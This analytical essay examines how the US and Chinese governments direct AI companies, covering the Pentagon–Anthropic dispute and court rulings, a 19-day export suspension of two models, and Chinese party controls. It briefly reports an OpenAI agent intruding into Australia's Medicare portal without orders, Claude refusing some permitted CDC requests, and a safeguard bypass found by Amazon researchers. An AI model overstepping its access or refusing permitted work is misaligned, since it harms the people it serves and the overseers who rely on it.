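Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The Energy Department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models, and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. The companies contribute models and engineers, and in return they work with scientists and data that few competitors could assemble themselves.

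The government has also become a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take almost 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grant money Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. The stake gives the government little formal control, because it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. But it gives the government a financial interest in Intel's success, much as its cut of Nvidia's H200 sales gives it an interest in selling chips to China.

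In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201: Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI; Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. The Army gets expert advice cheaply, and the executives learn what the Army needs, which is useful for a supplier.

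People also move between full-time jobs in government and industry. The AI Now Institute points to Michael Kratsios, who went from Scale AI to run the White House science office. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. Such people can help each side understand the other, but an official who expects to work for an AI company later has a reason not to antagonise it.

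### How the companies dropped their military bans

Google made its promise after thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In a letter quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, they asked Google to promise never to build "warfare technology". Google let its Maven contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

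In January 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses without announcing the change, which The Intercept noticed. OpenAI kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons. By December, it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Because Meta had published the model's parameters, its ban on military use could restrain law-abiding American contractors but could not stop the Chinese army.

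Google dropped its own ban in February 2025. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead it. In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work, arguing that they might never learn of harmful uses. Google signed the classified-network agreement anyway.

All three companies changed their policies before the awards of July 2025, and OpenAI and Meta did so under Biden, so the awards can't have caused these changes. The companies may have hoped for such work, and their executives may also have believed what they said about democracies. In either case, rivalry between states changed what the companies would sell and to whom, which is a different effect from making them test less.

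### How much the companies depend on the government

An award capped at $200 million over two years pays at most $100 million a year on average. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was above $40 billion, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's was above $65 billion. The award would have been at most 0.25% of OpenAI's revenue and about 0.15% of Anthropic's. It is no more than 0.025% of the revenue of Google's parent company, which exceeds $400 billion a year. The award mattered more to xAI, whose sales were far smaller when it won.

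These sums are small by the Pentagon's standards. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion, 50 times each of the July ceilings. A company like Palantir has good reason to fear losing the Pentagon's business.

Civilian agencies may become larger customers. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give federal, state and local governments a 40% discount, with no minimum purchase, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The company estimated that this could save the US government $1 billion. If the estimate counts only the discount, the government would pay $1.5 billion for services listed at $2.5 billion. Even if it spent all of that $1.5 billion in one year, it would account for about 2% of Anthropic's revenue.

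Government permission can be worth much more to an AI company than a Pentagon award. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion and its owner pays 10% a year for the capital. If the owner has already spent the money and a permit arrives six months late, the delay costs $2.5 billion in financing, or 25 times the yearly value of a Pentagon award. The owner would also lose sales and might lose its lead over competitors.

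Permissions probably give the government more power over AI companies than purchases do, but only if companies believe it might withhold them. Trump wants as many data centres as possible, so refusing permission to every company would defeat his own policy. OpenAI has also threatened to move its business abroad if Washington doesn't support it enough, according to AI Now. The government could more believably threaten to delay one company's project while approving its competitors', since the country would still get its data centres.

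### One champion or several

Such a threat works only because the United States has several leading AI companies. Many governments have instead backed a single national champion, a firm they favour because its success serves national power.

In the 1960s the United States blocked the sale of powerful American computers to the French nuclear weapons programme, and General Electric took control of Bull, France's main computer maker. The French government responded in 1966 by founding a French computer company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique. The company relied heavily on state orders and support and never became a strong competitor to IBM. Within a decade it merged with a company in which the American firm Honeywell had a large stake.

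The usual argument for a single national champion is that some industries are so expensive that dividing a country's money and engineers among several firms would leave them all too small. Training AI models is expensive enough to make this plausible. Michael Porter disputed this argument in *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990), citing Japanese industries in which several firms competed in the home market and then did well abroad. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion et al., 2015) found that, among Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007, state support did more for productivity in competitive industries, or when officials spread it across more firms.

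American policy on AI is closer to Porter's view. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company may change every month. (The administration does use the phrase "national champions", but for foreigners. In February 2026 Kratsios announced an initiative to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages.)

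A government with several national champions can bargain over price and replace a company that disappoints it, but the companies still race one another. A single protected champion might test for longer, like the developer without American rivals in the invented example at the start. That doesn't make protection a good safety policy, because officials would find it very hard to regulate a company they couldn't replace. But if a government supports several champions without setting a minimum level of caution, it also sustains the rivalry that makes them hurry.

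CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, describes a similar trade-off. Concentrating power in a few firms makes it easier for a state to watch them, but also easier for them to capture the state. CERRE also thinks American federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model by asserting influence over every layer of AI, from chips to applications. This fairly describes what Washington wants, but American companies can still negotiate terms with the Pentagon and sue it.

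### Arguments for and against the ties

Supporters say that American forces need the best available tools, particularly if China's forces are getting them, and that strength deters attack. Sankar, the Palantir executive in Detachment 201, has claimed that the West has already "lost deterrence" against China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy. His company sells the kind of tools that supporters want the military to have. Deterrence works best when a rival sees that it can't win by attacking but doesn't fear being attacked. But Michael told the Wall Street Journal that the aim was "an unfair advantage" and "absolute decision superiority". Chinese officials could reasonably see this aim as a threat, which is how the security dilemma begins.

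Another argument for close ties is that they let officials learn about AI risks early. The contracts oblige companies to warn the Pentagon about the risks of future models, and few regulators have anything comparable. But Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it is a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of their own products. The Pentagon also needs people who can check the warnings, but Toh and Ayoub report that it has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians. If the Pentagon classifies the warnings, legislators and other agencies may not be able to use them openly.

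The ties can also make it harder for the government to regulate AI companies. Hegseth wanted to remove Anthropic's models from military systems and had the authority to do so, but more than six months after the dispute broke out, the Pentagon had moved only about 90% of its classified work, according to Vincent. An official who wanted to suspend another model for safety reasons would face similar delays and would probably have less support. Using several suppliers reduces this problem, unless they all have the same flaw.

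Critics also expect military work to entrench the companies that already have it. By the Pentagon's count, mergers had reduced its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 in the 1990s to five. A newcomer in AI must obtain security clearances and adapt its model to classified networks before it can compete. Reflection's inclusion shows that officials can choose to admit a newcomer, although Reflection had Nvidia's backing.

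The ties also give Beijing grounds to treat American AI companies as part of the American military. The Genesis Mission's published goals are largely scientific, but Trump's order compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, a comparison that Katzke and Futerman warned would alarm China. China has already imposed sanctions on a smaller American technology company, the drone maker Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service and also supplied the US Army. After the sanctions in October 2024, Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone.

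## What happens when an AI company refuses its government

China punished Skydio for what it sold and to whom, but a supplier isn't necessarily a proxy. A proxy is an agent that a state uses in its contest with another state, and it has its own aims. The best evidence of how far a government controls a company comes from cases where they disagree. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor.

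### What would make a company a proxy

Economists analyse delegation with principal–agent theory. A principal, such as the owner of a house, gives a task to an agent, such as a builder, who has skills the owner lacks. But the builder wants to save money, and the owner can't see what goes into the walls, a problem economists call hidden action. The owner can inspect the work, pay only for good results, or sue if the roof leaks.

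Eli Berman and David Lake applied this theory to war in *Proxy Wars* (2019), a collection of case studies about how powerful states get other governments to suppress violence. They concluded that the powerful state has to make its rewards and punishments depend on the proxy's actions, because unconditional help produces little effort when the two sides want different things. In a chapter on Iraq, Lake blamed the US government for failing to do this with Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki.

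On this theory, to call an AI company a proxy, we would need to show that the government gave it a task in the contest with China, and that officials' power to reward or punish the company changed how it did the task. A contract alone doesn't show this. A company that takes customers from DeepSeek to make money helps the United States without being its proxy.

### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

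Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. In the autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

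Amodei argued that lawmakers didn't anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people unsupervised. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy, and the second that the government could not do without it. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government. The threats still made sense as bargaining, because either one would hurt Anthropic if it refused.

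An example with invented numbers shows how large and credible the threats had to be. Suppose that giving up the two restrictions would cost Anthropic the equivalent of $1 billion in lost trust, departing staff and compromised principles. A $100 million contract alone wouldn't persuade it. Adding the threat of a $5 billion sanction would, if Anthropic thought the sanction had more than an 18% chance of surviving in court, since 18% of $5 billion plus the contract comes to $1 billion. Expectations about how judges would rule therefore affect such bargaining before anyone sues.

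The government could do without Anthropic because the AI companies were racing each other. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the deadline. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. An hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his declaration would have stopped Amazon, which sells computing to the Pentagon, from renting Anthropic the data centres it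 runs on.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Emil Michael of the Pentagon emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

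### The case for each side

Trump and Congress, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the military fights. If every supplier could set its own limits beyond those in the law, commanders would have to remember which software they could use on which mission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Ending Anthropic's own contract might not have solved this problem, because other contractors had built Claude into their products.

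Anthropic answered that it had sought no say over operations. The two limits were contract terms that the Pentagon could read before signing, and the company had no technical way to enforce them on Claude Gov or see how the military used it. Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic didn't object to the operation Michael mentioned. "Lawful" is also a weak limit if Congress hasn't updated the law to address the technology and the government's own lawyers decide what the word means. A company that knows its model makes mistakes ought to warn a customer who plans to use it to kill people.

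The government's argument would justify ending the contract and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons, but not making the Federal Housing Finance Agency stop using Claude or barring a company that makes army boots from using it to write advertisements. The Pentagon may not have objected to the limits themselves, since OpenAI says its contracts forbid much the same uses. The dispute may have been mostly about who would ultimately decide what the limits meant.

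### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
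| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting courts manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

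In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which principal–agent theory would class as hidden action. Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term, so the law had little to do with its refusal. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote while negotiating with Anthropic. He had warned that the company might disable Claude during a battle, but the government no longer defended this claim, and nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't access a model once the military had installed it.

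Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated its right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose his ban on all commercial activity. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing.

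Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, read § 4713 more broadly. He held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but ruled that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Katsas thought the Pentagon had reasonably worried that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

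In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority relied on such refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them. The majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to train the model and, in theory, supply updates. But every AI company trains its models and supplies new ones, so this reasoning would also cover OpenAI and Google.

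Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a threat to national security. She thought Congress had aimed the law at dangers such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade group CCIA, whose members sell technology to the government, also complained about uncertainty for contractors.

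The courts could reach opposite results on supply chain risk because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The difference in wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Katsas believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, while Lin believed the company's public statements had provoked the punishment. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the angry posts of 27 February and the ban on all commerce, which look much more like revenge than a decision about what the Pentagon should buy.

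The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

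### The June suspension

The government's other action against Anthropic was faster and affected far more people. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

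The Commerce Department had long used export controls on chips, but this was the first time it was known to have applied them to a particular leading AI model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive could apply inside the United States because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

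The two products used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said such a finding shouldn't be enough to recall a product released to hundreds of millions of people, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days before the directive, the company had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Its position was consistent if it wanted a procedure with published evidence, but any developer would probably consider the evidence against its own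 model too weak.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic introduced criteria for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is, such as how easily someone could discover it and turn it into a weapon. It also invited outside researchers to report bypasses, according to GovCon Wire.

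No American statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but Anthropic needed approval for 19 days. If officials were alarmed enough, they could already use export controls in the same way to delay any American developer that serves or employs foreigners, which includes all the leading ones. But the government stopped only one company, and the 19 days were more than a third of the seven weeks by which the front-runner typically leads. A developer that expected the same treatment might test its safeguards more carefully before release, or it might tell the government less about their weaknesses.

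### Are technology companies powers in their own right?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies rival states in global influence. In his view, they exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, where they write the rules and decide who may take part. He cited, among other examples, social media companies' decision to shut out Trump, then still president, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A later case came in 2022, when Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

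Stephen Walt, a realist scholar of international relations, replied in the same year that technology companies wouldn't remake the global order. States control territory and armed force, and companies depend on states for the laws that protect their property. By 2025, Bremmer himself was writing about the fusion of technology companies' power with the state's.

The June suspension supports Walt. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and one of the world's most capable models, but it obeyed a letter from the Commerce Department the same day. If it had been sovereign over digital space, it would at least have disputed the letter first.

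The Pentagon dispute supports Bremmer's argument more. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic, but he never used the Defense Production Act to force it to work on his terms. The government also still wanted to work with Anthropic. In April, White House officials were discussing how to do so on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, although the company still says its exclusion has cost it billions in lost business.

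Anthropic had leverage because officials wanted its product, and it would lose that leverage if a competitor's model became clearly better. A company that wants to be able to refuse its government therefore has a reason to stay at the front of the race. Anthropic's refusal also suggests that it wasn't the government's proxy for the uses it refused. OpenAI's willingness to sign is harder to interpret, because a company that takes a contract for profit looks from outside like one following orders.

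### An intrusion that no state ordered

One of OpenAI's AI agents got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No government had ordered it to, and it was not acting as a state's proxy or on anyone else's behalf, but the American and Australian governments had to deal with the result.

International law makes a state responsible for private conduct mainly when the state instructs, directs or controls it. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels but was not responsible for their particular abuses, because it hadn't controlled the operations in which they committed them. By that standard, OpenAI's Pentagon contracts don't make the United States responsible for the Medicare intrusion. A state also must not knowingly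 let others use its territory to harm another state, but governments disagree about what that requires in cyberspace, and it would be hard to show that American officials knew about the intrusion in advance.

Australia can investigate OpenAI under Australian law and, as an American ally, can expect some help from the US government. Criminal law may be hard to apply, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended the access, and an AI agent isn't a person.

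The same accident in a Chinese government system would be much more dangerous. Chinese officials would know that OpenAI works for the Pentagon and may place engineers in American combatant commands. Washington would deny ordering the intrusion whether or not it had. Hidden action, which makes proxies hard for their own governments to manage, also makes accidents hard for a rival government to recognise. A developer that hurries an agent past its safety tests could therefore start a crisis that neither government wanted.

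### A sovereign under law

Hobbes would have objected to Judge Lin's injunction. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he lists the belief that the sovereign is subject to the civil laws among the doctrines that destroy a commonwealth. He argues that putting the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him, with power to punish him, "which is to make a new sovereign". Lin had no soldiers to enforce her injunction, but the government appealed against it instead of defying it. The American government, as the common power, can shut down a company's best product in an evening, but it sometimes obeys a judge's order to stop.

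How far judges restrain the government depends on which power it uses. They gave it little room to punish speech and a great deal to decide what the military buys. They might have given it even more over the June suspension. Anthropic won part of its case before Lin under the Administrative Procedure Act, the ordinary law for challenging agencies. It couldn't have used that law against the suspension if the Commerce Department relied on its usual statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic could still have made constitutional claims, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 19 days it needed to negotiate.

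Legal limits on the U.S. government also protect some foreign companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, when it listed the company as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it. China has no comparable remedy. When it complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States answered that national security was not a matter for the organization to judge.

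## How the Chinese party-state directs its AI companies

No leading Chinese AI company has publicly refused its government's terms as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. The companies may agree with what officials want, fear the consequences of saying no, or settle their disagreements in private. Chinese officials can also influence companies in ways that American officials can't.

### Party committees and one-percent shares

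The Communist Party's constitution requires any company with at least three full Party members to form a Party organisation, and company law requires the company to support that organisation's activities. In a state-owned company, the Party organisation discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it promotes the Party's policies and monitors compliance with the law, but has no formal right to choose products or research.

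A company can use such an organisation to show the authorities that it has understood an order, as ByteDance did in 2018. That April, the broadcasting regulator issued an ordinary order requiring the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes, because of vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised the next day, promising to strengthen Party work among his staff and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

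The state can also buy a "special management share", usually about 1% of a subsidiary, which gives it much more influence than an ordinary stake of that size. In April 2021 an investment company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for its Chinese video and news apps. The investment company filled one of the subsidiary's three board seats with Wu Shugang, a former official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A state fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. These shares are in units that distribute content, so they give officials more say over what users see than over how the parent company trains its models.

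### Permission to release a model

Since 15 August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the public in mainland China. Officials call this process "filing", but companies have to wait for them to accept the filing, so Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the reviews as licensing assessments.

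Under a national standard, a company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breach of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

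Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after approval. The approval process can therefore delay a release by months, at least when the rules are new. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had accepted 346 services. The process doesn't apply to a model that a company is still developing or uses only internally, so it does little to slow the training of more capable models.

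The CAC has since added rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, which took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required such services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to hand the conversation to a person if a user mentioned suicide. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents with human-like personalities, without waiting to see how strictly the regulator would enforce the rules.

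### A data leak that Beijing learned about from Anthropic

Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need approval to send "important data" abroad. The CAC defines this term broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability.

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of relaying their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, counts about 190 million exchanges, more than 151 million of them by Alibaba. Some requests were sensitive. According to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, DeepSeek allegedly passed on work for a city police bureau that included national identification numbers, and Moonshot AI allegedly passed on footage from cameras near military sites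 in Chengdu.

The CAC summoned all seven companies and then sent officials to interview executives and staff at the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). These accounts rely on unnamed sources. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on a penalty. Stan points out that the regulator can order a product withdrawn without going to court.

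If the accusations are right, the CAC had extensive legal powers over these companies but apparently didn't learn that they were sending police data to an American competitor until the competitor published the evidence.

### People, owners and exports

In March 2025 officials advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed approval for any foreign trip. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. The number of people affected is unclear because the sources are anonymous and neither company has commented.

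The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that national rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to "industrial or technological security". Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The limits may keep engineers from taking what they know to an American company, but they may also persuade ambitious young engineers to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said "these might be one way journeys" for Chinese scientists who had returned home, according to Information Age's *China restricts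 travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

In March 2026, Chinese regulators barred two co-founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent, from leaving the country during a review of its sale to Meta. Manus had begun in China, moved to Singapore and stopped serving Chinese users. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the company for about $2 billion, and several Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, announced an order to cancel the purchase, which the companies had already completed.

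Someone briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning against similar deals, because a completed purchase is so hard to reverse, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But in August Tencent and other original shareholders bought the company back from Meta (Caixin, *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026), and on 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). Beijing was able to undo a sale between a company in Singapore and one in California, probably because the founders were in China and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

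A draft of 16 October 2026 would make such sales harder to arrange. It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists the thresholds for models, which include 2 trillion parameters, a place in the world's top ten, and 10^26 computing operations. The main duties of California's SB 53 apply at the same amount of computing. While the draft is pending, companies must register before they license a listed technology to foreigners or let foreigners take control of it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

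The commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source work. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to publish models and license them overseas, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Foreign customers can also keep using a restricted model through a website or app, since the company doesn't hand over the model's parameters. So the draft has barely changed what the companies publish, but it would give officials a way to stop publication later.

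### Money, customers and chips

The central government set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. Cities add their own funds and "computing vouchers", which pay part of a company's bill at an approved computing centre. In July 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers and 400 million for data and the use of models. A city can use vouchers to favour local companies, or centres that run on Chinese chips.

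Such sums matter much more to a start-up than to a leading company. In October 2026 DeepSeek was completing a funding round of about 100 billion yuan, more than 160 times the value of Shanghai's computing vouchers. The round's main backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026), although many interested investors had state backing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had previously funded its research with his hedge fund's profits, so officials had little chance to influence the company as investors.

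The state is also an important customer. After DeepSeek released R1, local governments hurried to adopt it. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's models for tasks such as checking documents. Procurement rules shape the chip market even more directly. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

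Officials also limit which chips private companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. The regulator had published no rule against buying the chip. When Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200 three months later, Chinese officials held back most purchases.

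In July 2026, Chinese authorities told leading AI companies that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips if they stated how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips without abandoning self-sufficiency. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but China required most to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

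By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet approved their import. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier, and small quantities of the chips were arriving through intermediaries. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

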